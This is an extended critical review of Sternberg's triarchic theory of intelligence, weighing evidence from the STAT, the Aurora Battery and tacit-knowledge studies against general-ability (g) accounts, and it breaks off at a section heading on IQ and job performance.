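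False, relevant statements made the problems harder. Students took 5.6 seconds on average and got 12.7 percent wrong, compared with 4.4 seconds and 5.1 percent for the same problems without a statement. The error rate was highest, at 23.5 percent, when students had to add a word to a group. In one such problem, students read that flowers grow underground and then had to add "onion" to a list of flowers. Sternberg and Gastel acknowledge that these problems required an extra step of reasoning, so novelty did not cause all of the difficulty.

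Even true and helpful statements slowed the students on analogies, from 3.6 to 3.9 seconds, though they sped up the grouping problems, from 4.5 to 3.8 seconds. Sternberg and Gastel argue that Yale students solve simple analogies almost automatically, so a hint interrupts them. Automatic processing is the other half of Sternberg's account of experience. Yu and colleagues write that when a new task becomes routine, it frees mental resources for new challenges.

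The students also took conventional tests. Those who did well on the reasoning tests tended to solve the experimental problems faster, with a correlation of −0.39 when a statement came first and −0.31 when none did. They also tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.45 and −0.36. Sternberg's theory predicts that the more unusual problems will measure intelligence better, and the differences are in the predicted direction. But they are small enough to arise easily by chance among 60 students, and all the students came from one highly selective university.

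It is less clear what these problems measure. Sternberg and Gastel concluded that they measure fluid ability, which the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model already includes, and do so better than standard questions. In 2005, Sternberg nevertheless presented the same research as work on creative intelligence, and wrote that problems that are unconventional enough begin to reveal differences that conventional tests measure little or not at all.

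The two descriptions are partly compatible. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20 percent of the differences in errors, so the new problems could also measure something else. That might be creativity, willingness to follow odd instructions, or skill at keeping a false statement in mind. Sternberg and Gastel did not compare the scores with anything the students had invented. Their closest test was a set of mathematical puzzles that routine formulas cannot solve.

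Single-answer problems have a more basic flaw as a measure of creativity. Participants were given the original idea, that an object might be grue or a hand might hear, and only had to work out what followed. By Sternberg's account, people use creative ability to come up with ideas, but a participant could answer every question correctly without coming up with one. By contrast, nobody told Ruth to assume that a consumer protection law applied to landlords' late fees. Once the idea had been suggested, checking it against earlier rulings was mainly analytical work.

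People often have to set aside an assumption before they can have a new idea, and these tasks test whether they can do that. Each question has a single best answer, so researchers can score it objectively. But the tasks probably measure something that helps people to be creative, rather than creativity itself.

Sternberg later also used more open-ended tasks. In research with Elena Grigorenko, he asked Russian adults to describe the world as insects see it, and to imagine who might live on a planet called Priumliava. The researchers scored the answers for originality, plot development, and creative use of what the writer already knew. These tasks are much closer to the ordinary meaning of creativity, but scoring them depends more on the scorer's judgment.

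### Practical thinking and the common processes

In principle, the same analysis extends to practical problems. Ruth defines the problem with her job, compares her options and monitors the result, just as she would with a test question, but her aim is to adapt to her environment, shape it or leave it. However, Sternberg has mostly studied practical ability through tacit knowledge, which is what people need to know to do well in a setting but are not explicitly taught. He represents it as "if-then" rules for handling situations, such as "if the judge looks at the clock, finish the argument". These rules describe what a person knows without breaking down the time they take into encoding, inference and the rest.

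One early study gives some reason to doubt how much the common processes matter here. Sternberg reports that he and his colleagues showed 40 people photographs of couples and asked which were in a relationship and which were posing. They also showed them photographs of two coworkers and asked which was the supervisor. Both tasks require inferences from faces and posture, so if differences in a general ability to infer were important, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other. But the scores did not correlate with each other or with scores on conventional ability tests.

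Sternberg takes this as a sign that the skill is specific to each kind of judgment, though 40 people are too few to rule out a modest correlation. The processes could still be universal, with people differing mainly in what they know about couples and offices. But then the components would explain little about why one person is more practical than another. The best evidence for the components comes from analogies and logic problems, the analytical tasks that conventional tests already contain.

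### Are components an explanation?

In 1980, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted Sternberg's outline of the componential theory for publication with commentaries by sixteen psychologists. Douglas Detterman questioned whether metacomponents were needed and seemed to suggest that performance components were enough. For example, a person who infers and compares efficiently might solve analogies well without a separate planning process. Detterman returned to the point in a 1984 commentary on the triarchic theory, urging psychologists to understand components before postulating metacomponents.

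Sternberg thought it implausible that performance components could operate with nothing controlling them, but conceded that "debates without evidence will not resolve these questions". Detterman's caution was justified at the time, when a leftover constant was a large part of the case for metacomponents. The later finding helps Sternberg's case somewhat because it concerns planning itself.

Earl Butterfield had the opposite complaint, that metacomponents could take over the work of the separate components Sternberg then proposed for acquiring, retaining and transferring information. Sternberg replied that the number of categories is largely a matter of taste, and that he claimed no special status for his own. The later version of the theory has a single category for acquiring knowledge. Whether people plan before they start a problem is a question of fact, but dividing the components into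 exactly three kinds is mostly a convenient way to organize them.

Allan Collins and Hunt called the components unanalyzed "black boxes". Knowing that an inference takes 0.4 seconds does not explain how a person notices that a square has grown. Sternberg answered that any component can be split further, and that researchers should stop at whatever level is useful. His own level had been useful for training people to reason. That seems a fair answer for performance components, which at least have measurable times and let researchers make predictions about new problems.

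The theory is less convincing for metacomponents, which are control processes such as choosing a strategy. "Choosing a strategy" describes something intelligent people do well, but an explanation would have to show how they choose. James Pellegrino argued that calling a control process a metacomponent does not identify the process. Sternberg agreed but did not think the point applied to him, because he had named six metacomponents and explained how they might work.

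Daniel Keating worried that the list of components would grow without limit, and that a theory compatible with so many rival views was probably too vague. Sternberg replied that the list grows more slowly than the number of tasks, because tasks share components. He also named results that would count against the theory, such as evidence that a supposed component is not a separable process. But he accepted that his article was partly a framework for building theories, and that nobody can directly disprove a framework.

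In the same 1980 reply, Sternberg accepted that the evidence favored a general factor, g, which is surprising given his later work. He used components to explain g. Nearly every task requires people to encode information and plan a strategy, so people who do both well should have an advantage on nearly every test.

If analytical, creative and practical thinking all rely on the same metacomponents, people who plan and monitor well should tend to be better at all three. The three abilities should then correlate, which is a difficulty for a theory that treats them as distinct. Sternberg can respond that the correlations could be weak because people differ more in their experience with each kind of task than in the underlying processes. The claim that the processes are shared does not determine how strong the correlations will be, so it cannot show that there are three distinct abilities.

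## Do tests find three abilities or one general ability?

If analytical, creative and practical ability are distinct, people's scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly than their scores on tests of different abilities. Researchers can check this with the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT), which Sternberg developed in the early 1990s. The version for older high-school students and undergraduates has nine multiple-choice subtests of four questions each, plus three essays. Each ability has one subtest in words, one in numbers and one in figures, as well as one essay.

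| | Analytical | Creative | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Work out an invented word from its context | Solve analogies after accepting a false statement | Choose the best solution to a teenager's everyday problem |
| Numbers | Continue a number series | Calculate with an invented operation | Do the math for an everyday purchase |
| Figures | Fill in the missing part of a pattern | Find the rule in one series and apply it to a figure that looks different | Plan a route on a map |
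| Essay | Weigh the pros and cons of security guards in schools | Describe the ideal school | Give three solutions to a problem in one's own life |

Invented number questions can show how the three abilities are supposed to differ. An analytical question might be to find the next number in the series 3, 5, 9, 17, which is 33. A creative question might define an operation called "flix", which adds two numbers if the first is smaller and subtracts the second if the first is larger. The test-taker then has to work out 8 flix 3, which is 5. A practical question might be to work out what ten friends pay for ball-game tickets at $14 each if every fifth ticket is free, which is $112. Anybody who is quick at arithmetic has an advantage on all three, so researchers also have to check whether scores group by content instead of by ability.

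### Three factors that did not correlate

In a study published in 1999, Sternberg and three colleagues gave the whole test to 326 high-school students, most of them American. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides in advance which subtests depend on which factors and then checks how well that model fits the data. The results supported a model with analytical, creative and practical factors that did not correlate with one another.

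That result is surprising even under Sternberg's theory, in which all three abilities rely on the same planning and monitoring. Sternberg attributes it to the essays. The multiple-choice subtests tended to correlate substantially with one another but much more weakly with the essays. Multiple-choice questions contributed most to the analytical factor, while the essays contributed most to the creative and practical factors.

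The students were candidates for a summer psychology course at Yale, and their schools had identified all of them as gifted by one standard or another. They probably varied less in ability than the general population, and this range restriction may also have weakened the correlations.

Correlations were much higher in a less selected group. In *Un examen de la validez externa del STAT (Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test)*, Rojo Martínez, Prieto Sánchez and Castejón Costa (1998) quote correlations from the American research of 0.23 between analytical and creative scores and 0.14 between analytical and practical scores. They gave schoolchildren in the Spanish region of Murcia a multiple-choice version of the test for ten- and eleven-year-olds. In a random sample of 595 of these children, the same correlations were 0.56 and 0.64. The children were younger than the American participants and wrote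 no essays, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

### Three correlated abilities, or one?

In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test* (2001), Sternberg, the Spanish psychologist Juan Castejón and three colleagues left out the essays. They compared five models using the multiple-choice answers of 3,278 students in the United States, Finland and Spain. A single general factor fit relatively poorly. A model with three abilities that were allowed to correlate fit best, though the researchers described its fit as "far from perfect".

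This is better evidence than the first study because the sample is ten times as large and every question has the same format. However, the three abilities now correlate, which is compatible with a general factor above them. Chooi, Long and Thompson (2014), in *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (Level-H) is a Measure of g*, gave the multiple-choice questions to 343 students at two universities. Analytical scores correlated 0.60 with creative scores and 0.64 with practical scores, and creative scores correlated 0.57 with practical scores. If the three scores have only g in common, the square of the analytical score's loading on g is 0.60 × 0.64 ÷ 0.57 = 0.67, so the loading is 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.73 for the creative score and 0.78 for the practical score, and these loadings reproduce all three correlations exactly.

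A one-factor model of four tests can fail because it has only four loadings to reproduce six correlations. With three scores, it has three loadings for three correlations, so it can reproduce almost any positive values. A model with three correlated abilities therefore fits as well as one that adds general ability (g) above them, and more data of this kind cannot show which is right.

Grouping the subtests by ability might still explain something that g does not. Chooi and colleagues compared nine models of their students' answers. In the table below, a lower discrepancy (chi-square) means the model fits the data better. The comparative fit index normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually regard 0.90 as acceptable and 0.95 as good.

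| Model | Discrepancy | Fit index |
|---|---|---|
| Nine unrelated subtests | 1483.3 | 0.46 |
| One general factor | 771.5 | 0.89 |
| Three abilities | 740.0 | 0.91 |
| Three kinds of content | 738.7 | 0.91 |
| Nine subtests under g | 692.1 | 0.93 |
| Nine subtests under three abilities | 691.6 | 0.93 |
| Nine subtests under three abilities, with g at the top | 691.6 | 0.93 |
| Nine subtests under three kinds of content | 674.1 | 0.94 |
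| General factor with five adjustments | 663.3 | 0.95 |

A model with three abilities fits the test results better than one with a single general factor (a discrepancy of 740.0 versus 771.5). But a model based on three kinds of content (words, numbers and figures) fits just as well, although it groups the questions quite differently. Both probably fit better than the single factor because the four questions in a subtest resemble one another. People who are good at one number series tend to be good at the next, whatever ability the subtest is meant to measure.

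The models with a separate factor for each subtest allow for this. Among them, replacing g with three abilities lowers the discrepancy only from 692.1 to 691.6, almost no improvement for a model with three more parameters. Replacing g with three kinds of content lowers it by 18.0, well beyond what chance would normally produce. In this sample, knowing that a subtest uses numbers helps more in predicting which other subtests a student will do well on than knowing that it is "creative".

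Chooi and colleagues preferred the last model in the table, a general factor with five extra parameters. The comparison was not quite fair, because they made no such adjustments to the rival models. Adjustments that fit these 343 students also may not fit others. But the three abilities add almost nothing in the unadjusted models either, so the case against them does not depend on the adjusted model.

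The Spanish results point the same way, and a reader can check them without any modeling. Rojo Martínez and colleagues published the correlations among all nine subtests. The averages are:

| Pairs of subtests | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same ability, different content | 0.33 |
| Same content, different ability | 0.37 |
| Different ability and different content | 0.31 |

If the test measured three distinct abilities, the first figure should be clearly higher than the third. The evidence for a separate creative ability is especially weak. The numerical creative subtest correlated 0.49 with the numerical analytical subtest, but only 0.23 with the verbal creative subtest.

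The 2001 study is the best evidence for three abilities, and it had nearly ten times as many students as Chooi's. In a sample that large, even a slight tendency for scores to group by ability can make the three-ability model fit best of the five. That would be a real finding, but it would not mean that the abilities are very different from one another.

### Why the rejected model predicted grades better

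Chooi and colleagues also had the students' grades and their scores on the ACT or SAT, the two American college admission tests. The three-ability model, which they rejected, explained more of the differences in each of these measures than the general-factor model they preferred. For college grades, it explained 22 percent of the differences, compared with 14 percent for the general-factor model.

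A model with three predictors will almost always explain more of the students' grades than a model with one, even if the extra predictors are useless, because it can give each ability whatever weight best fits those students. A better fit therefore doesn't prove that the three-ability model is right. The sample was also small, with college grades on record for only 126 students.

The model also estimates how grades relate to abilities after removing measurement error. When those abilities are almost the same, small chance variations in the data can change the weights a lot. The last two columns therefore show how well the students' actual scores predict the same outcomes, calculated from the published correlations.

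| Share of differences explained | Three abilities (model) | Adjusted general factor (model) | Three actual scores | One total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school grades | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| College grades | 22% | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| ACT or SAT | 77% | 58% | 47% | 45% |

A college that used the analytical, creative and practical scores separately, with the best possible weights, would predict grades hardly better than one that added them up. The best weight for the practical score is slightly negative, so if two students had the same analytical and creative scores, the one with the higher practical score would be expected to get slightly worse grades. This conflicts with Sternberg's theory, but with 126 students it is probably due to chance.

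Still, a model can describe very well how answers to test questions correlate while leaving out something that matters for grades. The three-ability model's lead is a reason to look for such an omission. A proper test would calculate the weights in one group of students and use them, unchanged, to predict another group's grades.

An earlier Canadian study also produced a mixed result. In *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT) as a measure of academic achievement*, Koke and Vernon (2003) gave 150 undergraduates the STAT and the Wonderlic, a twelve-minute intelligence test that employers often use. All three STAT scores correlated with the Wonderlic and with one another, and a factor analysis that included the students' psychology grades found a single general factor. But when Koke and Vernon controlled for Wonderlic scores, the practical and total STAT scores still predicted grades,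 while the analytical and creative scores did not.

This is some support for practical ability, but such a short test measures general intelligence (g) imperfectly. Controlling for the test score therefore leaves some of g's influence in place, and the practical score could have picked it up. In contrast, Chooi and colleagues found that the practical score was the weakest of the three predictors of college grades (0.19, compared with 0.32 for the analytical score). Neither sample was large, and there is no consistent evidence yet that the STAT's practical questions add something of their own.

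### Ability or format?

The American psychologist Nathan Brody (2003), in *Construct Validation of the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test*, reviewed the research that Sternberg and his colleagues had published and argued that the STAT largely measures g. The figures that Rojo Martínez and colleagues quote from that research show why one might think so. American students' scores correlated with Raymond Cattell's nonverbal test of g at 0.50 for the analytical part, 0.55 for the creative part and 0.36 for the practical part. The supposedly creative questions were therefore at least as closely related to g as the analytical ones.

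Sternberg defended his theory in *Issues in the theory and measurement of successful intelligence* (2003), published in the same issue of *Intelligence*. Much of his case rests on test format. In 2005, he wrote that creative and practical abilities should probably be measured with other instruments as well as multiple-choice tests. Choosing the best of four answers requires judging ideas, which is analytical work even when the question is about a teenager's social life. On this view, a general factor in the multiple-choice subtests is expected and is not evidence against separate abilities that show up when people have to produce something.

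The argument is reasonable, but it also weakens some of Sternberg's own evidence. He cites the study of 3,278 students as support for three abilities, and that study used only multiple-choice questions. If such questions can reveal the three abilities, then Chooi and colleagues' finding so little sign of them counts against the theory. Otherwise, the theory loses the support of its largest study and has to rely on the results from the 326 students who wrote essays.

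In that group, ability and format are hard to separate. Even if creative and practical ability did not exist, and students differed only in how well they solved multiple-choice puzzles, wrote about the ideal school, and wrote about a problem of their own, the analysis would still find three factors. One would consist mainly of multiple-choice subtests, and each of the others would depend mainly on one essay. This is close to what Sternberg and his colleagues found.

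Sternberg has a partial answer. If the essays merely measured skill at writing, the creative and practical essays should have gone together, but they belonged to separate factors. The trouble is that a single essay is an unreliable measure of anything. A student may happen to have strong opinions about schools, or no interesting problems that week, and graders disagree. Unreliability weakens correlations in a predictable way:

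observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of the same test. As a hypothetical example, suppose the true correlation between creative and practical ability is 0.60, and the essay testing each ability has a reliability of 0.40. Scores on the two essays would then correlate at only 0.24, and the correlation could easily be lower in a sample of gifted students.

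Several essays for each ability would largely solve this problem. If Sternberg is right, students who write good essays for one ability, such as creative, should also do relatively well on the multiple-choice questions for that ability. If format matters instead, they should do relatively well on the essays for the other abilities. The STAT has only one essay per ability, which is too few to tell.

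Brody disputed Sternberg's reply in a short rejoinder, *What Sternberg Should Have Concluded*. Neither side could settle the question of format with the data then available.

Sternberg also makes a more general argument against g, citing the British psychologist Philip E. Vernon, who pointed out in 1971 that the factors an analyst finds are a convenient way to organize mental abilities and need not correspond to structures in the mind. In exploratory factor analysis, which looks for factors without starting from a model, infinitely many sets of factors fit the same correlations equally well. This is true, but it applies as much to analytical, creative and practical factors as to g.

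### Different tests in Russia

Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko next used entirely different tests. They studied 511 Russian schoolchildren aged 8 to 17, 490 of their mothers, and 328 of their fathers. For analytical ability, the adults completed series and patterns from Cattell's test, solved verbal analogies, and decided whether pairs of words were synonyms or antonyms. For creative ability, they wrote the pieces about insects and the planet Priumliava.

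The test of practical ability had two parts. In the first, adults rated their own skills, such as repairing household items, running the family budget, and organizing something that had become chaotic. In the second, they chose among five responses to each of four problems that Russian magazines were discussing at the time, including how to protect savings from losing value and what to do about a purchase that turns out to be broken. Since no response was clearly right, the researchers counted the most popular one as correct.

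An exploratory analysis found clear analytical, creative and practical factors in both the children and the adults, whether or not the method allowed the factors to correlate. Sternberg regards this as important support because the country, the tests and the type of analysis all differed from those in the earlier studies.

The later study does show that the earlier result was not peculiar to the STAT. But test format is a bigger problem here, because each ability had its own kind of test. The analytical tests had right answers, trained judges or raters scored the creative tests, and much of the practical test consisted of people's opinions of themselves. Scores for two stories by the same person, scored in the same three ways, will tend to agree more with each other than with scores on a vocabulary test. The same three factors could therefore appear even if creative and practical ability,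 properly measured, were closely related to g.

The Russian study also measured the adults' mental and physical health, using standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety and the adults' own reports of their physical health. The practical test was the best predictor of both, followed by the analytical and then the creative tests, and all three contributed. Sternberg concludes that a theory with all three abilities predicts success in life better than a theory with analytical ability alone.

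The health result is weaker than it sounds. People who are depressed often think poorly of their own abilities, so they are likely to rate both their practical skills and their health low. Illness can also lower practical scores by making it harder to keep a household running. The questions about savings and purchases avoid some of this because they do not ask people to rate themselves. Sternberg argues that if the popular answer was sometimes a bad one, the test would only have predicted less well. That is true if the errors are random, but people who choose the popular answer may also be more socially integrated, and perhaps less lonely or anxious as a result, which could make the test look better than it is.

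### The Aurora Battery

The Aurora Battery, a newer test for children based on the same theory, comes closer to what critics asked for. It measures each ability with several subtests in words, numbers and images, and uses both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In *The Revision and Application of Aurora in China*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2022) adapted it for Chinese children and gave it to 2,007 students in grades 4 to 8 at 13 schools.

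The researchers had to change the test as well as translate it. They dropped a subtest about silly headlines because it depended on American slang, and one with abstract shapes because almost all the children found it too easy. Four literature teachers wrote new Chinese questions for a subtest on words that sound alike. The final version had 15 subtests and 120 questions.

Cheng and colleagues compared a model that grouped the subtests by ability with one that grouped them by content, each with a general factor at the top. This time the ability model fit clearly better, with a fit index 0.041 higher. A third model, which combined abilities and content, fit best, but some subtests were so weakly related to their supposed content that the researchers chose the simpler ability model.

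This is the opposite of what Chooi and colleagues found with the STAT, and this sample is nearly six times as large. Cheng and colleagues report that other researchers have found the three abilities in Aurora scores in Saudi Arabia and among 400 gifted children in Iran. In Britain, a study of only the creative subtests found that they shared a general creative skill, and that grouping them by words, numbers and images did not help explain the scores.

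Test format could account for some of the difference between Aurora and the STAT. Four of Aurora's five creative subtests require open-ended answers scored by raters, compared with only one of the ten analytical and practical subtests in the Chinese version. The Chinese students also took the analytical, creative and practical parts separately. A child who was tired or bored during one part would have done worse on all the subtests of that ability, which would make the abilities look more distinct. Answer format doesn't explain the difference between analytical and practical scores well, since nearly all of those subtests had fixed answers, but the separate sessions could still have contributed.

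Comparing Aurora with other tests gives some further support for separate abilities. Another 443 students took Aurora along with a nonverbal intelligence test and a creativity test in which they wrote stories and drew pictures.

| Aurora score | Correlation with intelligence test | Correlation with creativity test |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Creative | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Practical | 0.45 | 0.33 |

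Aurora's creative score correlated more strongly with the creativity test than with the intelligence test, while the practical score showed the opposite pattern. This would be unexpected if all three scores measured only g. But the creativity test was open-ended, like Aurora's creative items, which may partly explain the stronger correlation. All three scores also correlated substantially with the intelligence test. Aurora most likely measures a general ability plus something specific to producing ideas. This fits Carroll's hierarchy of abilities almost as well as it fits Sternberg's theory, since both place broad abilities beneath a general one.

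There is less evidence for a separate practical ability. This comparison included no separate measure of practical ability for the practical score to predict, and the practical score correlated with intelligence nearly as strongly as the analytical score did. Cheng and colleagues recommend comparing Aurora with tasks that reflect children's real-world practical abilities.

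## Does practical intelligence predict success better than IQ does?

Sternberg's best-known evidence for a separate practical ability comes from workplaces. He and the psychologist Richard Wagner tested managers, salespeople and professors on what they had picked up on the job, and Sternberg later did the same with army officers. The researchers compared the scores with salaries, publications and performance ratings.

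### Knowledge that nobody teaches

The tests measure tacit knowledge, which is what people need to know for a job but nobody explicitly teaches them. Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg (2002), in *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence*, describe three features of it: people acquire it with little help from others, it concerns what to do in a certain kind of situation rather than facts, and it helps people reach their own goals. People often cannot put this knowledge into words, so it is called "tacit".

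One of their examples is a US Army company commander whose superior wanted to control every detail. The commander visited headquarters twice a day to coordinate with the staff, but took the superior only two problems: a lieutenant's troubled marriage and a gang among the soldiers. Another company commander kept going to the same superior with routine matters and lost the command after a year.

In Sternberg's "if-then" form, one rule here might be "if your superior interferes in details and you can solve the problem yourself, then solve it without reporting it". Another might be "if the problem could spread beyond your unit, then report it at once". The condition matters as much as the action, because keeping quiet could be a mistake under a different superior.

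School problems seldom require this kind of knowledge. Someone else has formulated them, they contain all the necessary information, and they have one right answer. At work, people often have to notice the problem first, and each possible solution has drawbacks. Hedlund and colleagues cite research on racetrack gamblers, whose skill at predicting the odds was unrelated to their IQ. They also cite research on grocery shoppers who could work out which product was the best value but did worse on a written math test.

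Experience helps people acquire tacit knowledge but does not guarantee it. In some studies, salespeople and managers with more years of experience scored higher on tests of it. In two others, people who had spent longer in the same job or organization scored lower, while those of higher rank scored higher. Hedlund and colleagues suggest that people who learn quickly change positions more often. The pattern fits that explanation, but anything else that gets people promoted could also produce it.

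### Scoring a test without right answers

To build a test, researchers collect incidents that taught somebody an important lesson about the job. They turn each incident into a short description with several possible responses. Test-takers rate the responses, and the researchers compare these ratings with a standard, usually expert opinion.

Sternberg describes a problem from the test for salespeople, in which a fairly cheap photocopier is not selling and the showroom has too many of them. The responses and ratings below are invented, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good).

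| Response | Experts' average | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask recent visitors why they did not buy it | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Cut the price before trying anything else | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Offer it to small firms that cannot afford larger models | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Tell customers that the larger models have sold out | 1 | 1 | 3 |

One way to score the answers is to square each answer's difference from the experts' average and add the squares. A lower score is better. Ana gets 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and Ben gets 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 18.

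Someone who rated every response 4 without reading them would also get 18, so scores depend partly on how people use the scale. The experts may also be wrong. A salesperson with a better idea than theirs would lose points for it, even though Sternberg's theory counts changing one's environment as part of practical intelligence.

Sternberg also describes a test that doesn't use the rating scale. The test-taker telephones the examiner, who plays a customer, and tries to sell advertising space while the examiner raises objections. This is much closer to the job, but it requires an examiner's time for each person tested.

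### Is tacit knowledge distinct from g?

Sternberg claims that these tests measure something distinct from general intelligence (g) and that they predict performance at least as well as conventional intelligence tests do. Either claim could be true without the other, because a test could measure something unrelated to both g and performance, while a test that mostly measured g could still predict performance very well.

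In 2005, Sternberg wrote that scores on tacit-knowledge tests do not correlate with scores on conventional intelligence tests. But tacit-knowledge tests for academics and for managers correlate with each other at about 0.5. He concluded that there may be a general factor of practical intelligence, separate from g.

Hedlund and colleagues had given a more qualified account three years earlier. They found no significant correlations with verbal reasoning among undergraduates, business managers or salespeople, but among army leaders the correlations ranged from near zero to 0.25. Another team's test of practical intelligence correlated 0.25 with g among undergraduates, while a Kenyan study found a negative correlation.

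Many of the participants came from highly selected groups. In *Use of Situational Judgment Tests to Predict Job Performance*, Michael McDaniel and colleagues suggest that the tacit-knowledge test for managers may have seemed unrelated to intelligence because the participants were Yale undergraduates. Range restriction could easily have this effect. Suppose tacit knowledge and IQ correlate 0.40 in the whole population, and Yale students' IQs are spread half as widely as the public's. The correlation among the students would be about 0.21. In a sample of 60, a correlation below about 0.25 is not statistically significant, so researchers would usually report finding no relationship.

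This explanation works less well for a study of Air Force recruits, who were not students at an elite university. Their scores on a tacit-knowledge test for managers had near-zero correlations with four parts of the military's aptitude test, including its verbal and mathematical parts. This is some of the better evidence that practical intelligence is distinct from IQ. But most recruits have never managed anyone, so they may largely have been guessing, which would also produce near-zero correlations.

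### Does it predict performance?

Wagner and Sternberg found that managers with higher tacit-knowledge scores tended to have higher salaries and larger merit raises. Among academic psychologists, the scores correlated with publications, citations and the quality of their departments. Salespeople with higher scores sold more and won more awards.

These correlations do not show whether tacit knowledge or success came first. A psychologist in a leading department has more chances to learn what such departments expect, so success could produce tacit knowledge as well as result from it. Salary is also a poor measure of success by Sternberg's own definition. The lawyer Ruth took a large pay cut to reach her goals by moving to legal aid, and that move would have counted against her in a study like this.

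The most impressive result comes from the Center for Creative Leadership, an American organization that trains managers. Business executives there took a tacit-knowledge test, an IQ test and several personality tests, then took part in a simulation of managerial work. Tacit knowledge was the best single predictor of how well they did in the simulation. It explained 32 percent of the differences in performance beyond what IQ explained, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 if the two tests were unrelated. It still improved the prediction after the researchers accounted for all the other measures.

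However, only 45 executives took part, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 55 percent. Range restriction among executives may also have weakened the correlation between IQ and performance.

Sternberg and his colleagues later tested 562 US Army participants. Scores on a tacit-knowledge test for military leaders explained 4 to 6 percent of the differences in rated leadership beyond what a verbal intelligence test explained. This equals a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24, much lower than in the simulation. The Army result is more believable because the sample was over twelve times as large and the ratings concerned people's real work.

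According to Sternberg, neither the conventional intelligence test nor the tacit-knowledge test for managers significantly predicted the army ratings. This supports his claim that a practical test can do better than a conventional one, but it is hard to reconcile with a general practical factor. If the same ability lay behind both tacit-knowledge tests, the managers' test should have predicted leadership to some extent. Specific knowledge of how to lead soldiers may have distinguished the better officers.

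Some results from other researchers agree with Sternberg's. Hedlund and colleagues report that tacit knowledge predicted managerial skill among bank managers in a 1998 study, but reasoning tests did not. A test of practical judgment predicted the performance ratings of new professionals in a US federal investigative agency, and g did not account for the result.

### Is it just job knowledge?

In 1993, Sternberg and Wagner attacked what they called the "g-ocentric" view of job performance, a pun on "geocentric." Several defenders of g replied in the same journal. Arthur Jensen defended the much larger body of evidence that g predicts performance, as did Malcolm Ree and James Earles. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that tacit knowledge is simply one kind of job knowledge, which psychologists had studied for years.

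In Schmidt and Hunter's account, people with more general ability (g) learn more about their jobs, and learn faster, and this knowledge makes them better workers. Suppose g correlates 0.50 with job knowledge, job knowledge correlates 0.50 with performance, and g affects performance only through knowledge. Then g correlates 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 with performance. A knowledge test would predict performance twice as well as an IQ test, and adding the IQ test would not improve the prediction, even though g would still be one of the causes of good performance.

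A tacit-knowledge test that predicts better than IQ is therefore no evidence against the importance of g. Sternberg's case depends on the claim that tacit knowledge is largely unrelated to g, since in Schmidt and Hunter's account the two should correlate. In one experiment that Hedlund and colleagues describe, prompts that helped participants pick out relevant information and put it together raised their tacit-knowledge scores the most. This suggests that practical knowledge and vocabulary depend on at least some of the same learning processes, though it does not show that people who are better at one are better at the other.

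Long before Sternberg's tests, employers were using similar ones, which psychologists call situational judgment tests. These describe a problem at work and ask people to choose or rate possible responses. In 2005, McDaniel and Deborah Whetzel argued that tacit-knowledge tests are situational judgment tests and that the evidence on all such tests bears on Sternberg's claims.

That evidence suggests the tests measure a mixture of abilities and traits. McDaniel and colleagues cite earlier research in which scores on one such test correlated with general ability, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and strongly with age and experience. One psychologist had concluded that an older test, *How Supervise?*, was essentially an intelligence test. The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015) reports that researchers have used situational judgment tests successfully to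 measure job knowledge, teamwork, leadership and personality. It adds that measures of practical intelligence tend not to be useful when they duplicate cognitive tests.

The format of a test therefore does not establish what it measures. One person may agree with the experts about the photocopier because she has sold photocopiers, and another because he can work out what customers are likely to want.

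### Gottfredson's critique and Sternberg's replies

The most detailed attack came from Linda Gottfredson, who had drafted the 1994 statement on intelligence. Her *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003) examined the case that Sternberg and seven colleagues had made in a 2000 book. She accused them of ignoring considerable evidence against their theory and creating an "illusion of evidence" by reporting results selectively. She also objected that their studies of what tacit knowledge correlates with were few, usually poorly documented, and limited to five occupations. She argued that such studies could not show that g was no longer the only highly general mental ability, whatever they found.

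The argument about generality is hard to rebut. Hundreds of studies across a wide range of jobs show that g predicts performance, and showing that practical intelligence is also a general ability would take comparable evidence. Sternberg has written that he and his colleagues measured tacit knowledge in over two dozen occupations, but those measurements support the claim only if the tests predict some outcome in each occupation.

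Her complaint about selective reporting also applies to at least one later case. In a 2005 article, Sternberg says that tacit knowledge does not correlate with conventional intelligence tests, without mentioning the 0.25 correlation that he and Hedlund had reported among army leaders. He had little need to omit it, since a correlation that low is easily compatible with a distinct ability.

Sternberg (2003) defended the work in the same journal in *Our research program validating the triarchic theory of successful intelligence*, and Gottfredson published a rejoinder. Elsewhere, Sternberg and his collaborators made a more modest claim than the one she had attacked. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, Grigorenko and colleagues accept that there is "solid evidence" that conventional tests predict performance to some degree in a variety of situations, and they would not want to replace those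 tests with tests of practical intelligence.

Cianciolo and colleagues offered a further reply, based on new tests, in *Practical intelligence and tacit knowledge* (2006). They suggested that specialized, job-related questions may have hidden how general practical intelligence is and how it relates to general intelligence. They developed three inventories about everyday life that people in any occupation could take, and tested whether a single factor could explain the correlations among these inventories and the STAT's practical questions.

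They concluded that practical and general intelligence overlap somewhat but are not the same, which moves Sternberg's side away from the claim that the two are unrelated. Their study is a better test of a general practical ability than comparing managers with professors, because it does not require knowledge of a particular job. However, a factor common to several tests of everyday judgment could still reflect personality or shared opinions about how people should behave. The study also examined what the inventories measure, so it provides little evidence on whether they predict success at work better than IQ does.

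### How well does IQ predict job performance?

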